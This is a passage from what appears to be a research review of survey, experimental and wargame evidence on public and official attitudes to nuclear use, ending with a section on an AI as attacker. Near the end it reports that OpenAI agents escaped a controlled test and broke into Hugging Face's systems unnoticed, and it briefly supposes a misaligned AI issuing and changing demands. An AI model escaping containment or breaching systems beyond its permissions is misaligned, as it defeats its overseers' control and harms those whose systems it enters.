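Hesse attributes the refusal to what Ukrainians expected from defeat. They thought their state and culture could survive a limited nuclear strike, but not a full Russian occupation. They knew what Russian troops had done to civilians in the town of Bucha, and many thought a compromise would only give Russia time to recover and attack again. In the inequality, V was very large, and Ukrainians could not count on being safe if they gave way.

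Many Ukrainians may also have doubted that the strike would come. Ukrainian news outlets explained at length why it would bring Russia no military advantage. After Putin's speech, people in Kyiv joked about holding an orgy on a hill in the city if the bomb fell, and a supermarket chain announced that it would have 16 checkouts open nearby. Hesse thinks the mockery helped to unite the country, though she accepts that it did not decide the contest. An explosion over the Black Sea would be harder to laugh off, because it would prove that Putin was willing to use the weapon.

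### What Russians said about using the bomb

Zelensky has argued that the Kremlin will not use nuclear weapons because it fears losing public support. If he is right, Ukrainians have less reason to believe a threat of further strikes. Smetana and Onderco tested the claim with two surveys, one before and one after the full-scale invasion.

*From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* surveyed 1,507 Russians in 2021. In its scenario, Russia was losing a war against NATO in the Baltic states and considering a limited nuclear strike to avoid defeat. Respondents disapproved of a demonstrative explosion in an unpopulated area about as much as they disapproved of nuclear strikes in a more escalated version of the war.

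In June 2024 the two researchers worked with the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, which interviewed 1,600 people in 50 regions. The survey described three possible uses of nuclear weapons. In the Ukraine scenario, Russia would otherwise lose Crimea, and in the NATO scenario, it would otherwise be defeated in the Baltics.

| Nuclear use by Russia | Agreed (%) | Disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
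| Strike on a NATO base in Poland | 29 | 71 |
| Strike on a military target in Ukraine | 28 | 72 |
| Demonstrative explosion over the Black Sea | 36 | 64 |

The demonstration was the most popular option, but only by 7 or 8 points. The comparison between Ukraine and NATO used 814 people, or about 400 for each story. If the group that read about the demonstration was of similar size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points. More strikingly, nearly two-thirds of Russians rejected an explosion meant to kill no one, which concern for victims cannot easily explain. They may have disliked the weapon itself, feared what would follow, or doubted that the demonstration would work.

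Russian support for a strike on NATO was 28 per cent in 2021 and 29 per cent in 2024, despite two years of nuclear threats by Russian politicians and commentators. Smetana and Onderco conclude that Russians' belief in the nuclear taboo is rather firm. *New Publication*, the Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the later journal article, says instead that the war may have made nuclear use seem more normal to Russians while also making them more afraid of NATO's response, with the two effects cancelling out. If so, support could rise quickly once Russians decided that NATO would not retaliate.

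Smetana and Onderco argue that fear of NATO cannot be the only restraint, because Russians were just as opposed to a nuclear strike on Ukraine, which NATO has no duty to defend. Their argument is reasonable, but Russians might expect NATO to respond to one anyway.

#### Polls that move more than the experiments

Levada has also asked directly whether using nuclear weapons in Ukraine could be justified. In April 2023, 29 per cent said yes and 56 per cent said no, according to CEPA, an American think tank. In June 2024 the figures were 34 and 52 per cent, according to Mind's *Poll* (2024), which notes that supporters tended to be older and to get their news from state media. Support reached 39 per cent that November. By June 2025 it had fallen to 24 per cent, according to Kohanets's *Three-Quarters of Russians Endorse War in Ukraine, 24% Back Nuclear Strike*. In late June 2026, 29 per cent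 said yes and 60 per cent said no, according to Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026).

The experiments measured opinion on only two occasions, so a 15-point fall between November 2024 and June 2025 makes the stability they found seem less certain. The peak came in November, when Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine and Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Shulga (2024), in *Putin's Nuclear Threats Scare Russians Too*, believes Russia launched it mainly to frighten Western capitals. The timing suggests that official messages can affect Russian opinion, but other events in the war could also have affected it.

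Much of the support may also come from people who assume that the other side would use nuclear weapons first. In a November 2022 Levada poll for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 3 per cent of Russians said that using a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine would be justified, 23 per cent said it would be justified only if the other side used one first, and 69 per cent said it would never be justified. The first two groups add up to 26 per cent, close to the 29 per cent who said, in answer to a different Levada question five months later, that nuclear use could be justified. Many of that 29 per cent may have been thinking of retaliation.

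#### Candour in an autocracy

Levada interviews people face to face in their homes, in a country that punishes criticism of the war, so some respondents may give the answer that seems safest. In the 2024 experiment, agreeing with the strike was presumably the safer answer because the government was considering it, yet about seven in ten respondents disagreed. If fear distorted the result, it probably made support look higher than it was.

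Fear may not explain much. Officials have been fairly careful in what they say about nuclear use, though television pundits have not, so a person could oppose a strike without seeming disloyal. The CEPA commentary adds that Levada's own evidence does not support the common Western belief that Russians are too afraid to answer its questions. But the most fearful people may refuse to be interviewed, and a survey cannot record their views.

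Opinion after an order from the Kremlin is much harder to predict. Ju and Byun found that many Chinese people who disliked nuclear use would still support a decision by their leaders. Russians' support for force also depends on how it is justified. *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* found that only about 8 per cent supported using force against Georgia or Latvia when given no particular reason. Average support rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when respondents read that the neighbouring country had provoked Russia. State television could present a demonstrative nuclear explosion as a response to a provocation. Although 64 per cent of Russians rejected such an explosion in 2024, they might therefore not protest if it happened.

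### Experiments on provocation

It is difficult to tell from history whether an attack makes it harder to back down. American support for war with Japan rose sharply after Pearl Harbor, and the attack may well have provoked people. But Americans may always have been willing to fight Japan if it threatened them directly, or they may have learned from the attack how dangerous Japan was. Dafoe and colleagues therefore designed an experiment to test such explanations separately.

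In February 2016, researchers recruited 1,761 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Everyone read about a tense dispute over the East China Sea, where the United States claimed the right to operate its forces and China wanted to restrict access. Four of the five groups also read about an incident. Respondents then said how far the United States should go to assert its claim.

| What respondents read | Would use military force (%) |
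|---|---|
| No incident | 40 |
| China shoots down an American plane, and the pilot dies | 64 |
| A Chinese plane makes close passes and almost hits an American plane | 46 |
| The same close passes end in a collision, and the American pilot dies | 58 |
| An American plane crashes in a storm, and the pilot dies | no clear change from 40 |

A single death that China caused deliberately raised support for using force by 24 points. The share of people who would accept at least a low risk of war with China rose from 42 to 58 per cent, and the share who would accept some American military deaths rose from 27 to 38 per cent. Only 6 per cent would accept any risk of war, however high, compared with 3 per cent in the group that read about no incident.

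The collision tests whether people are only reacting to new information about China. In both versions, the Chinese pilot flies equally dangerously, and whether the planes touch is a matter of chance. Respondents in the two groups had similar views of China's military strength and intentions, but support for force was 12 points higher after the collision. The storm tests whether people want to continue a policy because someone has already died carrying it out, which economists call the sunk cost fallacy. A death in a storm did not make respondents more determined, so the hostile encounter seems to have mattered.

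#### Honour and reputation

Dafoe and colleagues use "reputation" to mean the calculation that a country invites further challenges if it backs down. They use "honour" to mean the feelings and customs that make people think they must answer an insult, whatever the consequences. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a leader who cares only about reputation has good reason to act as though honour were at stake.

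Respondents also rated how important several considerations had been to them. Across the whole sample, they rated avoiding a war that might kill Americans, Chinese and others as most important. Those who read about the attack or the collision gave that concern less weight, and gave more to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. The effect on concern for American reputation was only suggestive. The experiment therefore supports honour and revenge as explanations more than it supports a calculation about future challenges, though people may not know exactly why they became more determined.

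This result can be reconciled with the Korean tripwire experiment, in which the deaths of American soldiers did not increase demand for nuclear retaliation. Dafoe and colleagues asked about military force in general, and people can want their government to stand firm without wanting it to use nuclear weapons.

#### A warning that kills nobody

Dafoe and colleagues think, based on historical cases, that an incident provokes people more when it is deadly, public, deliberate and insulting. A demonstrative strike with an ultimatum would be very public and clearly deliberate, and many people would find it insulting, but it would not be deadly.

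The near-collision is the closest equivalent to a warning strike in their experiment, because the Chinese pilot threatens the American plane and nobody dies. In that group, 46 per cent supported force, 6 points more than in the group with no incident. Each group had about 350 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that a threat without a death provokes people.

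Dafoe and colleagues believe that threats can provoke the public. Their examples include the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, when French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats and the American public was so angry that "not one cent for tribute" became a slogan. But Americans then did not have to fear that France would destroy one of their cities within days. After a nuclear explosion, fear would rise along with anger, and the East China Sea experiment does not show which would be stronger.

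### Why the Ukrainian answers may mislead

Ukraine was already at war, so refusing Russia's demands did not mean giving up a peaceful life. 95 per cent of people wanted to fight on even though Russia was bombing their cities. People in a country at peace would be comparing their normal life with the risk of a nuclear war, and the same explosion would shock them much more. Ukrainians also had reason to think they might win. When Kekst CNC polled them, their army had been recapturing territory since late August.

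The survey measured what people said they would do, and some Ukrainians may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that their country should surrender, so the 4 per cent may be too low. The experiments by Dill and colleagues guarded against this better, because respondents entered their choices on a tablet without the interviewer's involvement and never had to endorse surrender outright. They still found strong resistance, which is a good reason to believe the main result. But both experiments left out Ukrainians who had fled abroad, who may be more willing to compromise.

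No bomb had exploded when people answered these surveys, either. A chapter from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory argues that human reactions to a limited nuclear strike might do far more damage than the weapon, just as the response to the attacks of September 2001 dwarfed their direct effects. After an explosion over the Black Sea, people might flee Odesa and Kyiv, and foreign governments might press Ukraine to settle. But the comparison with 2001 also suggests that Ukrainians might fight on, because Americans responded to those attacks by supporting a war. The surveys are a poor guide to whether real fear would weaken Ukrainian resolve or real anger would strengthen it.

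### What a less committed public might do

Ukraine's allies had much less at stake, and nuclear threats affected them more. Hesse thinks the threats kept NATO out of the war and limited the weapons its members would supply. ICDS's *Nuclear Games 2024* (2024) similarly blames Russia's efforts to sway Western publics for limits on the types of weapons supplied and on their use against targets in Russia. According to Euromaidan Press, the Munich survey suggested the same contrast, since Ukrainians hardly worried about the danger of escalation that weighed so heavily on German policy.

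These limits were a small accommodation, made before any nuclear weapon had exploded. But officials set them, and it is unclear how much their citizens influenced them. The accommodation was also partly temporary, as many governments later sent tanks and other heavy weapons they had hesitated to supply.

People may not give way even when they have little at stake. In the East China Sea experiment, the dispute was over access to a distant sea, and only 40 per cent of Americans wanted to use force, but a majority did after one pilot was killed. Public support for fighting seems to depend on whether the attacker has killed the public's own people, which a demonstrative strike avoids. American officials who considered a demonstration in 1945 worried that a dud would stiffen Japanese resistance, but in the provocation experiment, deaths were the main thing that hardened people's resolve.

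The size of the demand probably matters more than the size of the explosion. In Ukraine, people's choices depended far more on whether Russia would control the government than on whether the risk of a nuclear strike was 5 or 45 per cent. Losing three regions mattered less than Russian control, and resistance to neutrality had weakened by 2025. A demand that a country at peace lift sanctions or bring some troops home would be much smaller than Russia's demands on Ukraine, and many people might think it foolish to risk a city by refusing.

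The attacker could also reduce the humiliation by making its demands in private. Dafoe and colleagues observe that states often start with private coercive demands, which let the target yield without seeming to. But a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, and citizens would want to know why their government had suddenly changed its policy.

Surveys about other situations suggest that a public not already at war would be more likely than Ukrainians were to accept a concession after a warning strike, if nobody had died and the demand was modest. Sukin and Seitz's experiment will let Americans choose between conceding and retaliating, though after an attack on a facility rather than an explosion at sea. The willingness to concede might not last. If the attacker made a second demand, people would learn that conceding had not made them safe, and they would have the same reason to refuse that Hesse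 found among Ukrainians.

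## Whether officials follow public opinion on nuclear use

Officials, not citizens, decide whether their country launches a nuclear strike or gives way after one. Surveys of the public therefore help predict what a government would do only if its officials share the public's views or pay attention to them. Most researchers who study this compare officials' answers with the public's. One team also told officials what the public wanted, to see whether their advice would change.

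### Telling officials about the polls

*Atomic responsiveness* reports an experiment that Smetana and colleagues ran in late 2024 and January 2025. They surveyed 103 sitting members of the British parliament, along with 420 American and 406 British government employees who worked on policy. Each respondent played the role of national security adviser and read a mock classified memorandum.

In the Iran scenario, the nerve-agent attack comes after the president or prime minister has publicly promised a nuclear response to any use of chemical weapons. The military offers two plans. Nuclear missiles would have a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would cause significant collateral damage, while conventional missiles would have a moderate chance and cause less damage. According to the memorandum, the government is divided. The memorandum also includes the poll, taken before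 the attack, in which 81 per cent of citizens supported a nuclear response in one version of the scenario and 81 per cent opposed it in the other.

The table gives the share of respondents who called each outcome likely, first when the poll showed opposition and then when it showed support. The last row comes from a different scenario, in which Pakistan has dropped four tactical nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir. The poll in that scenario covers Indian citizens.

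| Outcome | American employees (%) | British employees (%) | British parliamentarians (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | 34 to 57 | 26 to 42 | 19 to 35 |
| Own leader would prefer a nuclear strike on Iran | 48 to 67 | 37 to 59 | 23 to 36 |
| India's prime minister would prefer a nuclear strike on Pakistan | 61 to 82 | 58 to 83 | 64 to 77 |

In all three samples, reading that the public supported a nuclear strike on Iran raised the share of government employees who would advise one, most of all among the Americans. Employees who read nothing about public opinion generally gave answers between those of the groups told of support and of opposition, so public support seems to encourage officials and public opposition seems to hold them back.

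Most respondents' advice probably did not depend on the poll. A third of the American employees would have advised a nuclear strike when four in five citizens opposed it, and 43 per cent would not have advised one even when four in five wanted it. Assuming that nobody reacted against the poll, that leaves about 23 per cent whose advice followed it. The two polls were also very far apart, with public support at 81 per cent in one and at most 19 per cent in the other. If advice rose steadily with public support, a 10-point rise in support would add only about three or four points to the share advising a strike. Real surveys have usually found Americans much more evenly divided on first use, and a modest shift in opinion might have no visible effect on advice.

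The story also made public opinion more likely to matter. Its leader has made an explicit public threat, which creates audience costs, and Smetana and colleagues expect public opinion to matter much less when a threat is vaguer or less public. A poll can also change a government's decision more easily when the government is already divided.

They nevertheless call nuclear decisions a very hard test of public influence, because the strategic stakes could easily outweigh a poll. They also note that the effect was about as large as in experiments on conventional force. Members of Israel's parliament were 16 points more willing to strike Lebanon when told that the public supported it. The difference was 15 points among American military officers asked about operations in Somalia, and 19 among British parliamentarians asked about patrols in the South China Sea. Officials may weigh public opinion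 on nuclear decisions much as they do on other military ones. But the similar figures might also mean that a striking poll result on any subject sways about one respondent in six, because a short text gives them little else to go on. A real adviser would also have intelligence reports and the views of allied governments and colleagues to consider.

Government employees also thought that a supportive public would make their leader more likely to prefer a nuclear strike. Parliamentarians' answers differed in the same direction, but the difference could be due to chance. Believing this could affect what officials do even if they never change their own minds. An adviser who opposes a strike but expects the president to want one because voters do might start looking for allies against it before anyone has proposed it.

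### Why opinion may count for less after a nuclear attack

In the North Korean scenario, a nuclear attack kills more than 42,000 people. As in the Iran scenario, the leader has threatened nuclear retaliation and a poll shows either strong public support or strong opposition. The share who would advise a nuclear response was 9 to 11 points higher when the public was in favour, about half the effect in the Iran scenario. The poll changed estimates of the leader's preference by only 6 points among American employees and 8 among British ones. Of the three samples, only the British employees showed statistically significant effects.

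The American survey may have been too small to detect an influence from polls. About 140 American employees saw each version of the poll, which gives a margin of error on the difference of about 12 points, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect of 10 points. But effects in this scenario were consistently smaller, and Smetana and colleagues suggest several reasons. More officials supported a nuclear response to begin with, so there were fewer left for a favourable poll to persuade. North Korea still had nuclear weapons, and the need to destroy them or to avoid a second attack may have seemed more urgent than votes. Officials may also have expected the public to demand retribution after such an attack, whatever earlier polls showed.

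Each of these explanations is plausible, and the experiment cannot separate them. The North Korean and Iranian attacks differ in the weapon used and the attacker's arsenal, and the North Korean attack killed about four times as many people. Officials might have disregarded the polls because of the death toll alone. Comparing a chemical and a nuclear attack with the same death toll would show whether breaking the nuclear taboo matters in itself.

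### Opinion in other countries

Respondents expected public opinion to strongly influence India's prime minister, even though he too was responding to a nuclear attack. When the Indian public supported nuclear retaliation, the share who expected him to prefer it was 21 percentage points higher among American employees, 25 points higher among British employees and 13 points higher among parliamentarians, all statistically significant differences. Smetana and colleagues connect this with a familiar bias, in which people think their own leaders act on principle while foreign leaders yield to domestic politics.

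The officials' limited knowledge of India could produce the same pattern. American officials have some idea of how an American president would react to a nuclear attack, but few know much about Indian decision-making, so the poll may have been the most useful information they had. Specialists on South Asia might give it less weight.

Outsiders find a nuclear threat more believable when they know that the threatening country's public approves, so governments have a reason to cultivate that approval. Many of Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 have appeared only in Russian-language media, and Smetana and colleagues think the Kremlin may have wanted to prepare its own public. NATO has a campaign to "raise the nuclear IQ" of its citizens, partly so that they do not panic when an adversary threatens them. If governments shape the opinion that later seems to influence them, a poll showing support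 for a strike may be a sign that leaders were already considering one.

The experiment covered only a democracy. Foreign officials might care less about polls in Russia, China or North Korea, although surveys in Russia and China have found that people there also disapprove of leaders who threaten force and then back down.

### How far officials' own views differ from the public's

*Atomic Aversion* suggested in 2013 that elites "may not differ dramatically from the general public" in their views of nuclear weapons, but most later studies have found that they do. *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2022) compared a representative sample of German citizens with members of the German parliament. The survey covered nuclear sharing, the NATO arrangement under which the United States keeps nuclear weapons in allied countries. The two groups differed on nuclear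 use, American protection, withdrawing the weapons and whether worldwide disarmament is feasible.

*German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe* (Onderco and Smetana, 2021) surveyed 2,020 citizens and 101 members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Respondents doubted that the American weapons were militarily useful and disliked the idea of using them, and many in both groups wanted them removed. In a summary of their research reprinted by IGCC, a University of California institute, the researchers said that neither group was enthusiastic about nuclear use and that the difference between them was "neither linear nor simple".

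Britain has its own nuclear weapons, so its politicians are closer to a real decision. A survey by Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf, published in 2024, asked British parliamentarians and citizens about nuclear and chemical strikes. Smetana and colleagues cite it as evidence that elites strongly resist nuclear use even when it would bring major military advantages. In the Syrian study, by contrast, about half of the Americans surveyed chose nuclear missiles when these were much more likely to work. In the Iran scenario of *Atomic responsiveness*, only about a third of the parliamentarians would advise a nuclear strike even with strong public support.

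#### Salience and knowledge

Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, offers the fullest explanation of the difference. He ran parallel experiments on the American public before and after the war in Ukraine began, and on a group of American military officers and strategists. Members of the public were willing to support nuclear use, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant.

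Logan attributes the gap between the public and strategists to differences in knowledge and in salience, meaning how aware of and concerned about an issue people are. Most citizens rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them, whereas strategists study them professionally. Logan found that members of the public who knew a lot about nuclear weapons, or considered the subject important, were less likely to support using them, which brought their views closer to those of strategists.

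This is good evidence for his explanation, but it compares people who differ in other ways too. Some may read about nuclear war because they already fear it. When Koch and Wells gave randomly chosen Americans vivid information about nuclear harm, support for nuclear use fell, which makes it more likely that knowledge causes some of the caution.

If Logan is right, ordinary surveys may exaggerate how much support a strike would have in a long crisis, because weeks of news coverage would make the subject familiar and important to people. After a sudden attack, by contrast, people would care intensely but have little time to learn about it, and nobody has tested how they would answer in that state.

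The gap also seems to depend on the question. In July and August 2024, the Human Security Lab surveyed 750 serving or former members of the American armed forces and 750 members of the general public (*Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality*, 2024). Eighty-three per cent of each group said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area, according to UMass Amherst. Many of the military respondents will have had no more to do with nuclear planning than other citizens. But the question was also about a general rule, and the public tends to drop such rules once a scenario puts soldiers' lives at risk. Officials may differ from citizens mainly in keeping to the rule when breaking it looks useful.

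### What officials did in wargames

Unlike survey respondents, wargame players must argue for a decision and then face the opponent's reply. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines the declassified records of wargames that senior American officials played during the Cold War. According to a review by the political scientist Jan Ludvik, *Article Review 120* (2019), the officials played 26 games between 1958 and 1972, against opponents with and without nuclear weapons. The players included McGeorge Bundy, who advised presidents Kennedy and Johnson in real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Pentagon official who had played some of the games remarked on how realistic they now seemed.

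The officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons and much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Pauly counted the reasons players gave for holding back.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| No military need | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

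One game, DETEX, was designed to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks.

So officials can be more cautious than the public without having stronger moral objections. Their reasons fit Paul's tradition of non-use better than Tannenwald's taboo, and that kind of restraint should weaken against an enemy that cannot strike back. In the Iran scenario in *Atomic responsiveness*, which involves such an enemy, a third of the American employees would advise a nuclear strike even if the public opposed it. But most of those employees were not senior officials, and they had no colleagues to argue with.

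Ludvik praises the evidence but finds about a quarter of the coding debatable. He also worries about the scenarios. The appendix describes one game only as a crisis in Poland. If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, in which NATO did not intervene, nobody would have expected the players to use nuclear weapons, and their restraint would prove little.

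The records also contain little about voters. Players who worried about reputation may have been thinking of allies, neutral countries or future historians. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on Cold War debates about a Soviet first strike, argues that designers of nuclear scenarios should include the political obstacles to using nuclear weapons. A game that introduced protests, a hostile legislature and bad polls between rounds could test whether the effects in *Atomic responsiveness* persist when officials have to act.

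#### A game beside a survey

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, show how much results can depend on the method. In their online game, SIGNAL, three players each run an imaginary country and compete for territory and resources over five rounds. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, those weapons were all high-yield. In another 216, the two countries also had precise low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The researchers then surveyed 208 people about similar crises, asking them to recommend policies to their leader.

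The additional weapons made a large difference in the survey and almost none in the game. The regression results imply that about 33 per cent of survey respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended some nuclear use, compared with about 64 per cent of those who also had lower-yield weapons. In the game, at least one player used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of matches under either condition.

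Part of the difference comes from how the survey counted answers. Respondents could recommend several policies and then rank them. Nuclear use was the top recommendation of only about 9 per cent of those with high-yield weapons alone and 15 per cent of those with both kinds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many people included a small nuclear weapon among their recommendations but did not rank it first.

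This is a reason to be cautious about *Atomic responsiveness*, which asked respondents how likely they were to advise a nuclear strike but did not make them carry one out. Some of the people influenced by the poll may only have become more willing to consider a strike. The game is also a poor model of government behaviour. Its players were volunteers from a university laboratory and an online labour market who were competing for points, and nearly three-quarters of their matches ended in nuclear use, which governments have avoided since 1945.

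SIGNAL also provides only weak support for Logan's theory. Players with a background in national security were not clearly more or less likely to use nuclear weapons first. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to do so, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. However, Logan's officers and strategists were much more expert than almost anyone in the game.

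### Whether public opinion could act in time

*The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by Pauly, objects to relying on surveys of citizens because "the public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons". The possible speed of a launch decision strengthens this objection. An American president can order a launch without the consent of Congress, and would have minutes to decide if enemy missiles were on their way. Citizens might learn of the decision only after the weapons had exploded, too late to influence it through marches, elections or calls to members of Congress.

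But leaders can respond to public pressure before it arises, as Nixon's worry about an uproar over Vietnam shows. The Israeli parliamentarians in the experiment on Lebanon feared the political consequences of defying the public. *Atomic responsiveness* tests this kind of anticipation, since the poll in the memorandum was taken before Iran's attack and nobody in the scenario has protested.

Anticipated public opinion restrains leaders less than actual pressure does, however, because they may misjudge the public. A president who cannot run again has less to lose from unpopularity, though he may still care about his party and his place in history. Leaders may also expect the public to rally behind them after a strike, and the gap between preference and approval suggests many people would.

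Campaigners can reasonably take from the finding that officials respond to polls that persuading the public is worth the effort, but the same finding implies that a frightened or vengeful public could make officials more willing to use nuclear weapons. Florian Eblenkamp of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons wrote a response to the study, which the Peace Research Center Prague published with a rejoinder by Stephen Herzog, who co-wrote the study. In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) discusses how democratic debate can affect decisions on nuclear use and calls for a boundary between analysis and advocacy.

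The timing objection is most convincing when a government must answer a large nuclear attack within minutes, but polls had the least effect on officials' advice about nuclear retaliation anyway. A first strike to end a stalled war would follow weeks of argument, so officials would have time to read real polls. They would probably have time after a limited nuclear strike too. With no more missiles in the air, the government could take days to choose between retaliating and conceding, and pollsters would have published their first results by then.

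## An AI as the attacker

No published survey appears to have asked people how their government should respond to a nuclear strike, or any other armed attack, by an AI acting on its own. The nearest evidence is an experiment on nuclear threats that a computer would carry out, studies of how people blame machines, and polls on military AI and the fear of losing control of it. Any prediction of public opinion about an AI attacker has to be inferred from this evidence and from studies of human attackers.

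### A nuclear threat carried out by a computer

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether a nuclear threat is more frightening when a machine will carry it out. In their story, set in 2030, Russia has invaded NATO member Estonia. Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would make it, launching the weapon automatically if they detected a NATO attack.

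The idea behind the experiment comes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed enemy would be close to suicide, so the enemy may not believe the threat. Leaders can make it more believable by giving up some control over what happens next. The consequences would not deter a computer unless somebody programmed it to take them into account. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear explosion and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

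In September 2023, 800 British adults read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automatic system thought Russia 12.3 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line than did those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing it, by 20 per cent to 10.9 per cent. With about 400 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Yet between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing the line, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's duty to defend Estonia and to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

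The 12-point effect may be too high because the wording was so stark. For a second survey, of about 1,060 British adults, the researchers removed the sentence that gave the computer the final decision. In a third, 117 members of parliament read both versions in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz report some evidence in all three studies that automation strengthens a threat, but call it "somewhat inconsistent".

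The researchers had also expected the automatic system to make people see Russia as more dangerous and want higher military spending. In the first survey it did neither, probably because a nuclear threat from Putin himself had already alarmed people. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the research, reports both effects, but only in comparison with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. It also reports that the public, though not politicians, thought an automatic system was more likely to launch by accident.

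The experiment is the best available evidence on how people would feel about a nuclear weapon that no human controls. It is weaker evidence on how they would feel about an AI acting on its own, because the computer in the scenario only enforces a rule that Putin has set, and NATO knows exactly what will trigger the launch. A misaligned AI would make its own demands, could bluff, and could change its terms after people had met them.

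### Whom people blame when a machine kills

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on Americans. They varied how much a military drone did by itself and asked how much blame its operator deserved when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the drone was more autonomous.

An AI acting alone has no operator to blame, so people might blame the company that built it, the government that allowed it access to the weapons, the country the weapons came from, or the AI itself. Zwald and colleagues' experiment cannot show whom they would blame, and it concerns a mistake by the respondents' own armed forces, which people may judge less harshly than an attack on themselves.

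*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 article on American views of "killer robots", tested several reasons why people might dislike such weapons, including the risk of accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Americans' views depended on how prone to error they thought the weapons were. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that experiments on the subject have relied almost entirely on Americans and have often used terrorists as the target, which may raise approval. This research treats the machine as a government's weapon, so it offers little evidence of how people would see a machine that had become the enemy.

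### What polls say about AI and weapons

In the Reagan survey of November 2026, 32 per cent of Americans opposed putting more AI into military systems, up from 24 per cent a year earlier, according to Daily Sabah's *Israel loses ground as US opposition to arms shipments surges* (2026). Three-quarters were concerned about China's military use of AI. The American armed forces' use of AI to choose targets in the war with Iran probably explains little of the rise. Only 8 per cent of Americans had heard a lot about it, according to a poll by YouGov and the Institute for Global Affairs cited in Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026).

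Opposition is much stronger when a question mentions killing. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted in February for a technology think tank, 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75 per cent said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers. In a March survey of 2,200 adults by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, 75 per cent also favoured human judgement in decisions to use lethal force.

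The objection seems weaker outside the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compared support for six military uses of AI in nine countries. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country, but average support for it fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain. None of these polls asked about nuclear weapons. People who want a human to approve every lethal strike probably also want one to approve a nuclear launch, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly they want it.

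#### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company noticed at first. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow the development of AI, 13 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

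The poll cannot show that the break-in caused this worry. The share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but a 3-point change is within the margin of error for samples of this size. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had also resigned that month and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and most respondents had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

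Other polls that autumn found similar levels of concern. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Politico survey reported by Mother Jones, more than 60 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would kill everyone.

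But Americans seem to expect humans to be behind an AI attack. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that people were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43 per cent thought it very likely.

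This suggests that many people would not believe an AI had acted alone. A public that already expected China or Russia to attack with AI might blame one of them, as Americans blamed Spain for the sinking of the Maine without direct evidence. The findings about hostile states would then apply almost unchanged, and the public might demand retaliation against a country that had no part in the attack.

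### Pressure to retaliate

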